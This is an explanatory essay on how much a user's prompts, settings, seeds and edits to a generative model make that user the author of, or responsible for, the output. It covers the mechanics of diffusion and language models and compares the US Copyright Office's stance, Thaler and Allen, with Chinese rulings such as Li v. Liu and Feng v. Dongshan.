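# How much steering of a generative model makes a person responsible for its output

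## How people steer a generative model, and the kinds of responsibility at stake

A generative model is a computer system that developers train on large collections of text, images or sound to produce new material of the same kind. The user gives it an input, usually an instruction in ordinary words called a prompt. Someone who types "a fox in a red coat" into an image model gets a finished picture within seconds. The picture has a composition, a palette, a look on the fox's face and many other features that the user did not specify.

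Responsibility for those features has practical consequences. If the picture is good, the user may want to own the copyright and stop other people from using it. If it copies somebody's drawing, or is defamatory or deceptive, somebody may want to sue the user, the provider (the company that trains the model or offers it as a service), or both. The United States, China, the United Kingdom and India each have a rule or a ruling on when a person counts as the author of something a computer helped to make. These differ a good deal, and several depend on exactly what the user did.

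### From a prompt to a picture

Many image generators are diffusion models. In training, developers add random noise to captioned pictures and teach a network to predict the noise so that software can remove it. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise.

Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used software library for text-to-image models, describes how they make an image in its guide *Text-to-image*. The software converts the prompt into numbers that the network can use and fills a grid with random values, called noise. The network uses the prompt to predict which part of the grid is noise, the software subtracts some of that noise, and the cycle repeats. A typical image takes 20 to 50 rounds, according to *Text to image*, Transformer Lab's manual for another such tool. A decoder then turns the grid, a compressed version of the image, into pixels.

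In many systems the network makes each prediction twice, once with the prompt and once without it. *Controllable Diverse Sampling through Pullback Directions* (2026) describes this technique, classifier-free guidance, as a way of strengthening the match between picture and text. In symbols:

ε = ε₀ + s × (εₚ − ε₀)

Here ε₀ is the prediction without the prompt, εₚ is the prediction with it, and s is the guidance scale, a number the user can often set. If the two predictions for one cell of the grid are 2 and 3, a scale of 1 gives 3 and a scale of 7.5 gives 9.5. So the prompt shifts every round of a process that would have produced some picture without it.

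Chance comes in mainly with the starting noise. A random number generator produces this noise from a starting number called the seed, which determines every value in the grid. Some variants also add fresh noise in later rounds. Adobe's *Understanding Firefly API Seeds* explains that computer programs cannot produce true randomness, so the variation is pseudorandom. It looks like luck to users because they usually never see the seed.

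The same seed, prompt, settings and software should give the same picture, and they very nearly do. In *Seeds*, the image-generation service Midjourney reports a 99% match for its version 8.1, but it tells users to assume that a seed may stop working as expected if they come back to it later. Hugging Face's *Reproducibility* notes that graphics chips and ordinary processors generate random numbers differently, and that even an identical seed does not guarantee the same result.

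### From a prompt to a text

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities, randomly draws one token according to them, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Each draw changes the probabilities for everything after it, whereas an image model may use chance only once, at the start.

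The user's main control over this is the temperature, T, which divides the scores before the software converts them:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and pᵢ is its probability. Suppose that after "the fox wore a red" the probabilities at temperature 1 are 60% for "coat", 30% for "scarf" and 10% for "hat". At temperature 0.5 they become about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at temperature 2 about 47%, 33% and 19%. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token, which should remove chance.

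In practice, sending a model the same request at temperature 0 often does not produce the same answer. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to one model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the texts diverged further from there. The differences came from the load on the server. Computers round their sums, the rounding depends on how many requests the machine handles together, and a tiny difference occasionally changes which of two close candidates the model picks. When the team rewrote the arithmetic so that the number of requests no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran somewhat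 slower. This kind of unpredictability therefore results from an engineering choice by whoever runs the model and from other customers' traffic, neither of which the user controls.

### What each control fixes, and what it leaves open

**The prompt** usually settles the subject, and often the setting and general style. But according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), outputs may include content the user never specified and omit content the user did. Some services also rewrite a short prompt into a longer one before the image model receives it, as ChatGPT did for the image model DALL·E 3. Hugging Face documents an optional rewriting step for the image model FLUX.2 that has its own temperature setting, so the rewritten prompt can vary by chance before the starting noise is generated.

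**A negative prompt** lists what the user does not want. The software typically replaces ε₀ in the guidance formula with the prediction for the negative prompt, which steers the picture away from what the prompt lists. A user who rules out a hat has still not decided what the fox will have on its head.

**The guidance scale** sets how closely the model follows the prompt. Cloudflare's *FLUX.2 [flex]*, a page for developers who run that model on Cloudflare's servers, offers a range from 1.5 to 10 and warns that higher values reduce realism. Raising the scale adds no detail to the request.

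**The number of steps** mostly trades time against finish. It carries no information about what the picture should show.

The evidence on how much **the seed** matters seems to conflict. Midjourney tells its users that seeds affect the final image less than the prompt or the model version does. Yet *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the starting noise, which the seed sets, strongly influences colour palettes, poses and other low-level traits regardless of the prompt. Images of a lion and a cat made from the same seed often share a layout. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) cites earlier studies showing that some starting noises produce pictures faithful to the prompt even under weak guidance, while others drift away from it even under strong guidance.

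These findings are compatible. Midjourney is mostly warning that reusing a seed won't carry a style or a character from one prompt to another. Within a single prompt, the seed can still determine where the fox stands and which colours surround it. Pose and palette are close to what matters in copyright law, but the seed gives users less creative control over them than it appears to, because they can't tell what seed 31 or 32 will produce until the pictures appear. A user can keep a seed after liking its result, but can hardly choose one in advance for its effect.

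**Small add-on models** narrow the output further. *Diffusion Templates* (2026), a paper on combining such tools, describes two common kinds. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a small set of extra trained numbers that shifts a large model towards a style, subject or field. A ControlNet is an extra network branch that makes the image follow a structure the user supplies, such as edges, a depth map, a human pose or an outline. How much a user contributes through a LoRA depends largely on who made it. A designer who trains one on her own drawings has put something of her own into the system, but this is less obvious if she downloads a stranger's.

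**A supplied sketch** can be fed to a ControlNet, which uses the lines to guide the structure while leaving colour, texture and light open. It can also serve as the starting picture. The software then adds noise to the sketch and removes it again, guided by the prompt. A higher "strength" setting adds more noise, so the result can depart further from the sketch.

**Regenerating one region**, or inpainting, changes part of an existing picture. The user paints a mask over that part and writes a prompt for it. This is the most local of the controls, though Hugging Face's *Inpainting* warns that models trained specially for the task, which blend the edges better, are also more likely to alter the area outside the mask. The user can force that area to stay the same, but this leaves a visible join. With OpenAI's current image model, a user can also direct an edit by laying a transparent sheet of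 markings over a picture, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide*. Similarly, a writer can highlight one paragraph in a chatbot's editor and ask for changes to that paragraph alone.

Not every service offers all of these controls. OpenAI's *Image generation* lists quality, size, format and compression as the adjustable settings for its image models, and these have little effect on what the picture depicts.

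### Four ways to make one poster

The differences between legal tests are easiest to see in a single case. A designer commissioned to make a winter poster of a fox in a red coat uses an image model in one of four ways.

- **Version (a), the single prompt.** The designer types one short prompt and uses the first image that comes back.
- **Version (b), the revised prompt.** The designer revises the prompt and the settings 200 times, looking at each result before deciding on the next change.
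- **Version (c), the pick.** The designer writes one prompt, has the model produce 200 images from it, and picks one.
- **Version (d), the plan.** The designer begins with a plan: the fox on the left, looking back over its shoulder, brass buttons on the coat, birches behind. The designer then regenerates chosen regions until the picture matches.

Versions (b) and (c) involve the same number of images and possibly the same final picture. But in (b) the designer's reaction to one image shapes the request for the next, while in (c) the designer's only contribution after the prompt is choosing an image at the end. That choice may also be narrower than 200 images suggests. *Controllable Diverse Sampling through Pullback Directions* points out that random noise alone does not guarantee meaningful variety under a fixed prompt, so many of the foxes could look alike. Only version (d) has a standard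 that existed before the pictures.

In each version, however, the fox may closely resemble a character from a children's book that is still in copyright. The designer may or may not know the book.

### Four senses of "responsible"

People say that the designer is responsible for the poster and can mean quite different things by it.

They may mean that the designer is its **author**, the person the law credits with the work's form and who therefore normally holds the first rights in it. Most of the legal tests are about whether the designer is the author in versions (a) to (d).

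They may mean that the designer is a **cause** of it. This is true in all four versions, since there would be no poster without the designer's request. But the provider is also a cause, and so, less directly, are the illustrators whose pictures went into the training data. Causation in this sense applies to too many people to do much to settle who is responsible, so legal rules that rely on it have to specify whose contribution counts.

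They may mean that the designer is legally **liable**, so that a court can order the designer to stop or to pay. Or they may mean that the designer has a **duty to check** the poster and answer for it, which means examining it carefully before it goes to the printer, perhaps searching for similar characters, and dealing with the client if something is wrong. This duty exists before any harm occurs, and even if none ever does.

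The four kinds of responsibility need not go together. The poster in version (a) might have no legal author, yet the designer could still be liable for distributing it. An employer can be liable for an employee's copying without having drawn or typed anything. A designer who searched carefully but missed the book has arguably done everything the duty required, and may still lose in court.

### The legal ideas the tests rely on

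Copyright protects expression, not ideas. Anyone may draw a fox in a red coat, because that is an idea, but a particular fox with its own proportions, line and colouring is expression. In the poster case, if the designer's prompt conveys only an idea, it does not make the designer the picture's author under American law. For the same reason, the owner of the copyright in the children's book cannot object merely because somebody else has made a picture of a fox in a coat.

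Copyright protects a work only if it has **originality**, which means that it comes from its author, without copying, and shows a little creativity. In the United States, the Supreme Court calls the required level of creativity "extremely low", a phrase the U.S. Copyright Office quotes. Effort can't replace creativity there, so the hours spent on 200 revisions don't make a picture original by themselves. The revisions must put some of the designer's creative choices into the picture.

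**Infringement** means doing something the law reserves to the copyright owner, such as copying a work or distributing copies, without permission. The owner generally has to show that the later work derives from the earlier one and takes a substantial part of its expression. Pure coincidence is a defence, but generative models make it harder to argue, because a designer who has never opened a book may be using a model trained on its illustrations.

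Liability comes in two broad kinds. Under **fault liability**, defendants are liable only if they acted carelessly or knowingly, as when a driver runs a red light. Under **strict liability**, they are liable without proof of either, as manufacturers in many countries are for injuries from defective products. Liability for direct copyright infringement is usually strict. A designer who printed the fox in good faith may therefore infringe just as one who typed the character's name into the prompt would, although good faith can reduce what the court orders them to pay.

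## Prompts as instructions: the American test

In the United States, a person who creates an original work owns the copyright from that moment. But to sue over an American work, the owner must first apply to register it with the federal Copyright Office. The Office is therefore often the first to decide whether someone who used a generative model is an author, though courts can overturn its decisions.

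The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output to count as its authors. Works that include AI-generated material can still be registered. By then the Office had registered hundreds of them, and each registration covered what a person had contributed, for example by arranging or editing the output.

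### The Office's argument

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. An author is the person who determines a work's expressive elements, meaning its particular wording, composition, line or colour.
2. A prompt conveys ideas and instructions, which copyright does not protect.
3. The model determines how those instructions turn into a picture or a text, and fills in whatever they leave out.
4. Revising the prompt and running it again gives the user more results to choose from, but no more control over any of them.
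5. So prompts alone do not make the user an author, as long as the technology works this way.

To show how much the model determines, the Office gave Google's chatbot Gemini a prompt for a photograph of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday paper and smoking a pipe in stormy weather. The prompt also specified a centred composition, soft light, "highly detailed wood" and other visual qualities. The picture had the cat, the glasses and the pipe, but not the detailed wood. The prompt did not mention the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose or expression, so the model determined these. It also added an unrequested human hand holding the newspaper. The Office ran the same prompt again and got a very different cat.

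The example shows that this prompt left most of the picture's form open. It can't show that every prompt must do so, and the Office picked the prompt. But several commenters had made the more general point behind the example, that words and pictures are different media, so something has to interpret one as the other. Universal Music Group cited a text-to-music service that warns its users that text cannot fully define a piece of music.

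The Copyright Office gave two reasons why repeated prompting does not make the user the author of the output. First, effort does not count, under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Feist v. Rural* (1991). Second, a revised prompt operates in the same way as the first one. The Office described the user as "re-rolling" the dice and ultimately accepting one of the system's interpretations.

The Office said its conclusion depended on the state of the technology, and that a different one might be right if users gained more control over expressive elements. But if services rewrite prompts automatically more often, users may have even less control than they do now.

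### Where the definition of an author comes from

The idea that an author determines a work's form goes back to *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony* (1884). Napoleon Sarony had photographed Oscar Wilde, and a printing company copied the picture. The company argued that a photograph is the product of a machine and has no human author. The Supreme Court defined an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin" and decided that Sarony was one. Before the exposure, he had decided how the picture would look by posing Wilde, choosing and arranging the costume and draperies, arranging the light and shade, and evoking the expression on Wilde's face.

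In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989), a group that campaigned for homeless people had conceived a sculpture and hired an artist, James Earl Reid, to make it. Both claimed the copyright. The Supreme Court described the author as, in general, the person who "translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression", and held that Reid was an author. The main dispute was whether he counted as the group's employee, so the Court did not have to decide how detailed a client's instructions must be to make the client an author too.

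On that point, the Copyright Office relies on the appeals court in the same case, which treated a commission with detailed suggestions as a contribution of ideas only. But the court also thought the sculpture might well be a joint work, partly because the group had supplied the base and directed the project as it went along.

An author can leave the physical work to somebody else. In *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce* (1991), Andrien had a printer combine and reletter a set of maps under his detailed direction. A federal appeals court held that he was the author, because the printer had not changed the substance of his expression. The court also required the other party's work to be "rote or mechanical", a condition the Copyright Office now applies to AI. A prompter whose model merely transcribes is in Andrien's position, but the Office considers today's prompters much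 closer to somebody commissioning a sculpture.

### *Thaler v. Perlmutter*: no human author claimed

*Thaler v. Perlmutter* began when Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register copyright in a picture that he said a system called the Creativity Machine had made autonomously. He named the machine as the author. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed, holding that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being". The ruling did not decide whether people can own AI art, though news coverage often treats it as if it did.

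The court relied mainly on the wording of the Copyright Act, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a filing in a later case. Several of the Act's provisions make no sense if the author is a machine. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years. When an author dies, certain rights pass to a widow, widower, children or grandchildren. Applicants must also state the author's nationality or domicile.

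Thaler later argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine, but he raised this too late for the court to consider it. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Mills 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). That refusal is not a ruling on the merits. *Thaler* leaves open how much a human has to do, since Thaler stated in his application that no human had done anything.

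### *Allen v. Perlmutter*: 624 prompts

Jason Allen, a Colorado artist, claimed to be the author of *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image he made with Midjourney in 2022. It won first place at the Colorado State Fair.

He told the Copyright Office that he entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney returned four candidate images each time, which would come to about 2,500 pictures. He picked one, had Midjourney generate four variations on it, and accepted one of those. He then enlarged the image, used Photoshop to fix cosmetic details and flaws, and enlarged it again with Gigapixel AI.

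Allen would not show the Office his prompts, saying that disclosing them could be like explaining a magic trick. Instead, he listed what they covered, including the subject, type of scene, tone, use of colour, composition and era.

His application, dated 21 September 2022, named him as sole author and did not mention AI. The Office found out about Midjourney because the prize had made national news. The examiner accepted that Allen's edits had added "new creative authorship" and offered to consider registering the picture if he disclaimed the part Midjourney had generated. He declined, and the Office refused the application on 13 December 2022. It turned down his requests for reconsideration on 6 June and 5 September 2023, according to a timeline by the law firm McBrayer. Allen sued on 26 September 2024.

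On 25 August 2025 Allen asked the court to decide in his favour without a trial. In the motion, which IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) quotes, he argued that nobody could call the picture "garden variety" when it had "literally won a state art competition". He also compared Midjourney to a camera. Edward Lee, a law professor, filed a brief supporting him on 3 September, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*, though in 2023 Lee had told the Copyright Office that a prompt of one or two words was unlikely to be enough for copyright.

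The government replied on 16 January 2026 and asked for judgment in its own favour. Its lawyers wrote that the Copyright Office had never found the picture unoriginal, but had objected that much of the originality was not Allen's. They pointed to Midjourney's documentation from the time, which advised users to keep prompts short and simple, told them that anything they left out would be randomised, and warned that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. They also cited examples from the Office's files, including a prompt for a happy white bunny with low ears that produced four quite different bunnies, several with high ears and one with an ear missing.

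A prompt for a bunny is weak evidence about a prompt that someone refined more than 600 times. But the Office had no better evidence because Allen kept his prompts secret. He bears the burden of proof, and without the prompts he has no good way to show which features of the picture he asked for.

The written arguments are complete. McBrayer expected the judge to rule in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still pending on 28 May, when Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement* (2026) appeared, and the judge had apparently not ruled by late August.

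The eventual ruling may settle less than both sides hope. Because the court is reviewing an agency decision, it will defer to the Office on the facts, but it must decide for itself what "author" means in the statute. If it thinks Midjourney produced even a modest share of the picture, it can uphold the refusal on the ground that Allen would not disclaim that share. The government says that if Allen wins, the court should have the Office reconsider his application rather than order it to register the picture.

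### The photographer

Allen's comparison with a camera challenges the idea that an author has to determine the expressive elements of a work, because photographers determine only some of them. Somebody who photographs a forest doesn't design the leaves, and a wildlife photographer who leaves a camera running doesn't know which animal will walk past. If these photographers are authors, it seems arbitrary to deny authorship to someone who spent weeks directing Midjourney.

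The Copyright Office answers that even a wildlife photographer chooses the angle, location, speed and exposure, and that the copyright rests mainly on those choices. It distinguishes Jackson Pollock's splattered paint from AI output on similar grounds. In the *Allen* litigation, the government's lawyers added that photographers do not own everything in their pictures either. *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television* (2013) concerned a photograph of a father carrying his daughter piggyback outside a church. The court held that the copyright did not cover the pose, their clothes, or the church against a blue sky.

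That second answer also helps Allen. If photographers own the part of a picture that comes from their decisions, prompters should own the part that comes from theirs. Allen would then get some protection, though not the unlimited registration he wants. To resist this, the Office has to argue that writing "medium shot, centred" in a prompt is a different kind of act from standing in the right place with a camera.

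When a photographer steps to the left, geometry determines how the view changes, and the photographer can see the change in the viewfinder before pressing the button. A prompter who types "seen from the left" can only request that view, and the new image may also show a different fox. The difference is in how reliably the instruction takes effect, and software developers can reduce it.

Allen's lawyers also cited a 2004 law review article by Christine Haight Farley, who wrote that Sarony relied on assistants to stage the scene and operate the camera. The government calls this irrelevant because the Supreme Court did not consider it in 1884. That is a fair reading of the precedent, but it is less satisfying in principle, because Sarony, whose case is the leading one on machines and authorship, may have made his photograph by instructing other people.

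### The film director and the art patron

In *Lindsay v. R.M.S. Titanic* (1999), a federal judge in New York held that a film director could be an author of footage that other people shot, if he controlled the operation so closely that the footage matched his own conception of it. The director, Alexander Lindsay, had planned the filming of the wreck with storyboards and instructed the crew on lighting and camera angles, but he never dived to the ship.

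Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Humans as Prompt Engineers* (2023) uses the example of Jeff Koons, who gives hired craftsmen very precise instructions. The craftsmen do not usually count as co-authors, although this may partly reflect the customs of the art world. By analogy, a very detailed prompt that the machine merely carried out could make the prompter an author, but according to the post, such cases would probably be exceptional.

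The Copyright Office accepts that prompting resembles commissioning, but distinguishes the two because people who hire an artist can oversee, direct and understand what the artist does. Depending on what each of them contributes, the result may be the artist's alone, a joint work or a "work made for hire", which belongs to whoever hired the artist. A model cannot be a joint author or sign a contract.

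The law firm Perkins Coie's commentary *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance on Copyrightability of AI-Generated Works* objects that the Office never clearly explains why a user with enough influence over the result can't count as overseeing the process. The legal points about contracts and joint works don't explain this, because they show only why users cannot acquire the model's share of the work, not why users would have no share of their own. A patron who contributed real expression to a human artist's work would be a co-author, and it would be strange if the same contribution counted for nothing because the artist was software.

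So the Office's argument depends on the claim that prompters contribute only ideas. Some older cases support it. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a client's representative told programmers what the software should do and how it should sort data, and the court held that she was not an author of the program. In *M.G.B. Homes v. Ameron Homes* (1990), a builder gave a draughtsman a thumbnail sketch of the floor plan he wanted and approved the finished drawings, and the court held that this did not make him an author either. Allen's situation resembles the builder's more than Lindsay's because, as the government points out, he never claimed to have specified the number of people, the particular dresses or the placement of the light.

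### Whether a prompt conveys only ideas

Some long prompts contain much more than an idea. Three American copyright professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, told the Copyright Office that a person whose instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their original conception should count as its author. The Office accepts that a sufficiently creative prompt can have its own copyright as a piece of writing, and that a highly detailed one could contain expressive elements the user wants. But it says such a prompt still doesn't control how the system processes those elements.

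The Canadian copyright lawyer Sookman (2025), in *Understanding the Copyrightability of AI*, disputes the premise using two established American doctrines. Copyright can protect an original combination of ideas even though it protects none of them separately. It can also protect a work's structure, such as a novel's plot, sequence and themes, against someone who copies none of the wording. Sookman argues that if a prompt contains a protectable structure and the output reproduces it, the user should have copyright in that much of the output, though he accepts that the protection would be thin.

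Suppose a novelist writes a ten-page outline with characters, scenes and a twist, and a language model turns it into a story. If a stranger wrote and sold a story from the same outline without permission, the novelist could probably sue, because the stranger's story would contain the novelist's expression. The model's story contains it too, so it is hard to see why the novelist would have a claim against the stranger but no rights in the structure of the model's story.

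The Copyright Office says that when users put their own work into a system and it is still recognisable in the output, they keep their rights in what they put in. One of its examples is a user who has the system convert their first-person story to the third person. The Office distinguishes these "expressive inputs" from prompts that merely communicate a desired outcome. I don't expect this distinction to hold up well for text, because an outline is both an expressive input and a description of the desired outcome.

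The Office's position is stronger for images. An image prompt describes the picture in words, so much less of what the user wrote can appear in the output. Sookman's argument is therefore stronger for novels than for posters, and the leading American disputes have been about images.

### Whether repetition adds control

The Evangelical Christian Publishers Association, in its comments to the Copyright Office, compared repeated prompting to a painter dabbing at the canvas until the picture is right. The Authors Guild compared it to spinning a roulette wheel until the ball lands where the player wants, and the Office sided with the Guild.

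Several people have argued that prompting can amount to authorship. Hugenholtz, a Dutch copyright scholar, thinks that works made by repeated prompting can qualify for copyright, because people exercise enough creative control when they conceive and revise them. Sookman says that unpredictable results do not rule out control if the user keeps rejecting those that don't fit what they want. The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence* reports that Allen described his prompts as deliberate steps towards a picture he already had in mind.

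The government developed the dice comparison in its filing. It found no sign that the earlier 623 prompts affected how Midjourney processed the last one. Each time, Allen could only take the whole picture or discard it and run another prompt. The government also rejected the argument that Allen became the author by adopting a result he liked. Allen had relied on a 1951 case, *Alfred Bell v. Catalda*, in which the court remarked that an engraver startled by a clap of thunder may adopt the resulting slip as his own. The government answered that the slip would still be the engraver's own work, and noted Allen's concession that picking up a shell on the beach may not make it yours.

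This is convincing about Midjourney in 2022, except that the first 623 prompts did influence the 624th, because Allen had seen their results and chose his words accordingly. Whether that amounts to control depends on whether changing the wording reliably produced the change he wanted. Revision is close to gambling if "no cake" tends to produce a cake, but the painter is the better comparison if the system follows the new words and leaves the rest of the image alone.

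The government seems aware of this. In a footnote, it says the case does not concern the newer image models, released from early 2025, that let users edit a picture step by step in plain English. Editing this way has since become common, and even a clear win for the Office in *Allen* would not settle how the law treats it.

### Two versions of the fox poster

Version (a), the single short prompt, fails the American test at every step, and even most of the commenters who wanted more protection for AI-assisted work would agree. The designer supplied only an idea, and the model determined the rest. If a rival copied the fox onto its own posters, the designer would have no copyright claim over the image, though any slogan the designer wrote might be protected if it was long and original enough.

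Under the Office's reasoning, the answer is the same for version (b), because the 200 revisions give the designer more attempts but no more control over the result.

Whether that is right depends on what changed between attempts, and why. Suppose the sixtieth picture shows the fox facing the viewer. The designer adds "looking back over its shoulder", and in the next picture the fox has turned its head while the coat and the trees are unchanged. The designer has now chosen the pose after seeing the alternative, much as Sarony chose Wilde's. The Office would reply that countless different foxes could be looking back over their shoulders, and that the model drew this one. That is true, but it supports limiting the designer's rights to the combination of elements the designer chose, as *Harney* does for photographers, and doesn't show that the designer chose nothing. To claim even those limited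 rights, the designer would need to have kept the prompts and the intermediate pictures, and to be willing to show them.

Now suppose that the fox turned its head as requested, but the birches also became pines and the scarlet coat became maroon. The designer may like the new picture better and continue from it. After 200 rounds of this, the designer would have decided on hardly anything in the final poster, and the Office's comparison to dice would be fair.

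## Settings and revised prompts as creative choices: the Chinese test

On 27 November 2023, less than three months after the U.S. Copyright Office rejected Jason Allen's application for the last time, a court in Beijing ruled that a man was the author of a picture he had made with an image model. He showed the court four pictures and three rounds of changes, whereas Allen had entered at least 624 prompts.

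The Beijing Internet Court, which specialises in online disputes, decided *Li v. Liu*. *China GenAI Litigation Update* (Ran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) says that China's copyright statute has no rule on AI output, so judges have to apply the general definition of a work.

### What Li did

Li wanted a photographic close-up of a young woman at dusk. For the trial he recorded a video in which he made the picture again, and in the Beijing Internet Court's *Li v. Liu* (2023) the judges set out his steps:

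1. He downloaded a ready-made package of the image model Stable Diffusion. He added a model that another user had tuned for realistic portraits of Asian women, and a LoRA (a small add-on model) for a Chinese style of dress.
2. He typed a prompt that asked for a colour photograph, taken outdoors in "golden hour" light, of a "japan idol" with dreamy black eyes and reddish-brown plaits. It also named a make of film and a lens.
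3. He entered a long negative prompt. He had written only its first eight terms, which ruled out painting, cartoons and the like. He copied the rest from a list that somebody had shared in an online forum.
4. He set 33 steps, a height of 768, a guidance scale of 9 and the seed 2692150200, and generated a first picture.
5. He changed the weight of the LoRA to 0.75 and got a second picture.
6. He changed the seed to 2692150199 and got a third.
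7. He added words such as "shy", "cool pose" and "viewing at camera" to the prompt and got the fourth, which he published.

Strangers had made both add-on models and most of the negative prompt. Switching to the neighbouring seed in the sixth step was hardly a creative decision, since Li couldn't have known what it would produce until he tried it. He mainly contributed the prompt, the words he added at the end, his choice of models and settings, and his decision to stop at the fourth picture.

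Li also told the court that he had learned by experiment how the frame's proportions affect the image. He said a square frame produced a close-up, 3:2 a half-length portrait and 2:1 a full figure, while 1:2 sometimes produced two people. So a setting that looks purely technical could change what the picture showed, at least in the software he was using.

### How the court got from the settings to a work

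Chinese law protects intellectual achievements in literature, art and science that are original and can take a definite form. The judges easily found that the picture met the requirements of field and form, because it looked like any other photograph or painting. They focused on whether it was original and an intellectual achievement.

An intellectual achievement has to contain some human thought. The judges looked at everything Li did between having the idea and settling on the final picture, and counted his design of how the woman would appear, his choice and ordering of the prompts, his settings, and his judgment about which result matched what he had in mind. The requirement is easy to meet, since the designer in version (a), who types one short prompt for a fox poster, has also put in some thought.

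Originality is harder to satisfy. The author must have made the work independently, and it must show the author's personal expression. The judges excluded "mechanical" achievements, where anyone who follows the same formula gets the same result. For image models, they added that a picture contains more personal expression when the request differs more from other people's and is more specific about the elements and the composition.

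The judges accepted that Stable Diffusion had basically "drawn" the lines and colours. But Li had designed the woman through his prompts and the layout through his settings, and he had kept adjusting both after he saw the first picture. They thought these adjustments showed his aesthetic choices and personal judgment.

The judges also relied on a demonstration at trial in which Li changed individual prompts and settings and got different pictures. They reasoned that different people would therefore produce different things with the same model, so the picture was not mechanical. This reasoning is the weakest part of the judgment. The demonstration shows that the picture was one of many possible ones, but Li need not have chosen the features that set it apart. Changing the last digits of a seed also produces a new picture. Li's adjustments are better evidence, because he was responding to something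 he had seen when he asked for a particular pose and gaze.

The Beijing judges and the U.S. Copyright Office hardly disagree on the facts. Both say that the model turns the user's words into lines and colours. The Office concludes that the model has determined the expression, but for the Beijing judges it was enough that the user's choices were visible in the result. Ran and colleagues write that Chinese courts do not require a one-to-one match between the user's input and the output.

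### Why neither the model nor its developer was the author

The judges compared prompting to commissioning a painting, as the Copyright Office does, but drew the opposite conclusion. They wrote that a commissioned painter is normally the creator, because the painter has a will of their own and puts their own judgment into the picture. Because a model has no free will and is not a legal person, a court has only one possible creator to consider, the person using the model as a tool.

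Chinese law allows only natural persons, companies and other organisations to be authors, so the model was not one. But it doesn't follow that Li was. If a patron who gives a painter instructions contributes only ideas, the same instructions are still only ideas when given to a machine. A picture can have no author, as is the case under American law when a machine makes it alone. The commissioning argument rules out the model, the only other candidate for authorship, but the case for Li has to rest on the originality finding.

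The developer had put plenty of thought into Stable Diffusion, but the judges held that this thought went into making the tool, not Li's picture. The developer did not intend to make the picture, did not decide its content in advance and took no part in generating it. The licence also stated that the developer claimed no rights in the output.

The judges gave policy reasons for their decision. They described technical progress as machines gradually taking over human work, and noted that a smartphone photograph can still qualify as a work although the phone does far more than a camera once did. They thought that protecting pictures like Li's would encourage people to create with the newest tools. According to Ran and colleagues, Chinese critics reply that the courts have overlooked how much of the output users cannot control, and that Chinese law requires an author to produce the work "directly".

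That objection predates image models. Mondaq's *AI-Generated Content* describes a ruling on an article written by software, in which the court faced the same objection and held that the claimant's employees had performed creative acts by selecting the types of data, the conditions that triggered the software, the template and the language materials. Choosing a template, however, fixes much of an article's form, while a prompt for a "cool pose" leaves the pose to the model.

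### An apology and 500 yuan

Li had posted the picture on the social media platform Xiaohongshu and tagged it as an AI illustration. A few days later Liu, who had about 46,000 followers on another platform, used it to illustrate a poem about love in March. Xiaohongshu's watermark, which carried Li's user number, was gone.

The court held that Liu had infringed Li's rights to make the work available online and to be named as its author. It ordered Liu to post an apology for at least 24 hours and to pay 500 yuan, about 70 US dollars. Li had asked for 5,000 yuan. Liu had argued that AI pictures are nearly worthless, and submitted an advertisement offering more than 12,000 pictures of women for 9.9 yuan in total. The judges did not accept that such pictures were comparable to Li's, but they awarded the lowest sum the statute allows when nobody can calculate the loss.

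The court recognized AI-assisted authorship on one condition. It held that good faith and the public's right to know required Li to label the picture clearly as AI-generated, and that his tag was enough.

### The butterfly chairs

Courts in Changshu and Wuhan followed with similar decisions in favour of users. Then, on 19 March 2025, the People's Court in Zhangjiagang, Jiangsu province, became the first Chinese court to refuse protection to AI-generated pictures, in *Feng v. Dongshan*, according to China Law Insight.

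Feng used Midjourney to design three children's chairs shaped like butterflies. *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) gives her prompt, which asked for a jelly texture, the "shape of cute pink butterfly", a glass texture and a light background. She posted the pictures and the prompt on Xiaohongshu, hoping to interest furniture makers. One company contacted her, but the talks failed. The defendants then made similar pictures using her published prompt, modified the design over several rounds and put chairs on sale. Feng asked for 200,000 yuan and the destruction of the stock.

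The court distinguished pictures that a person makes with AI as a tool from pictures that the AI mainly generates by itself. For a picture to belong to the first group, the user has to document how it was made and show distinctive choices and changes, such as refining the prompts or adjusting the settings to alter the first output. Feng had accepted the first output unchanged. When she tried to generate the chairs again with nearly the same prompts, she got visibly different ones. The appeal court in Suzhou upheld the decision.

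Her failed attempt could count against her in two ways. It might mean that she couldn't prove where the pictures came from, or that her prompts had never determined what the chairs looked like. The U.S. Copyright Office made the second point with its two cats. The Zhangjiagang court seems to have meant the second as well as the first, since it took the differences as a sign that the designs lacked an author's expression.

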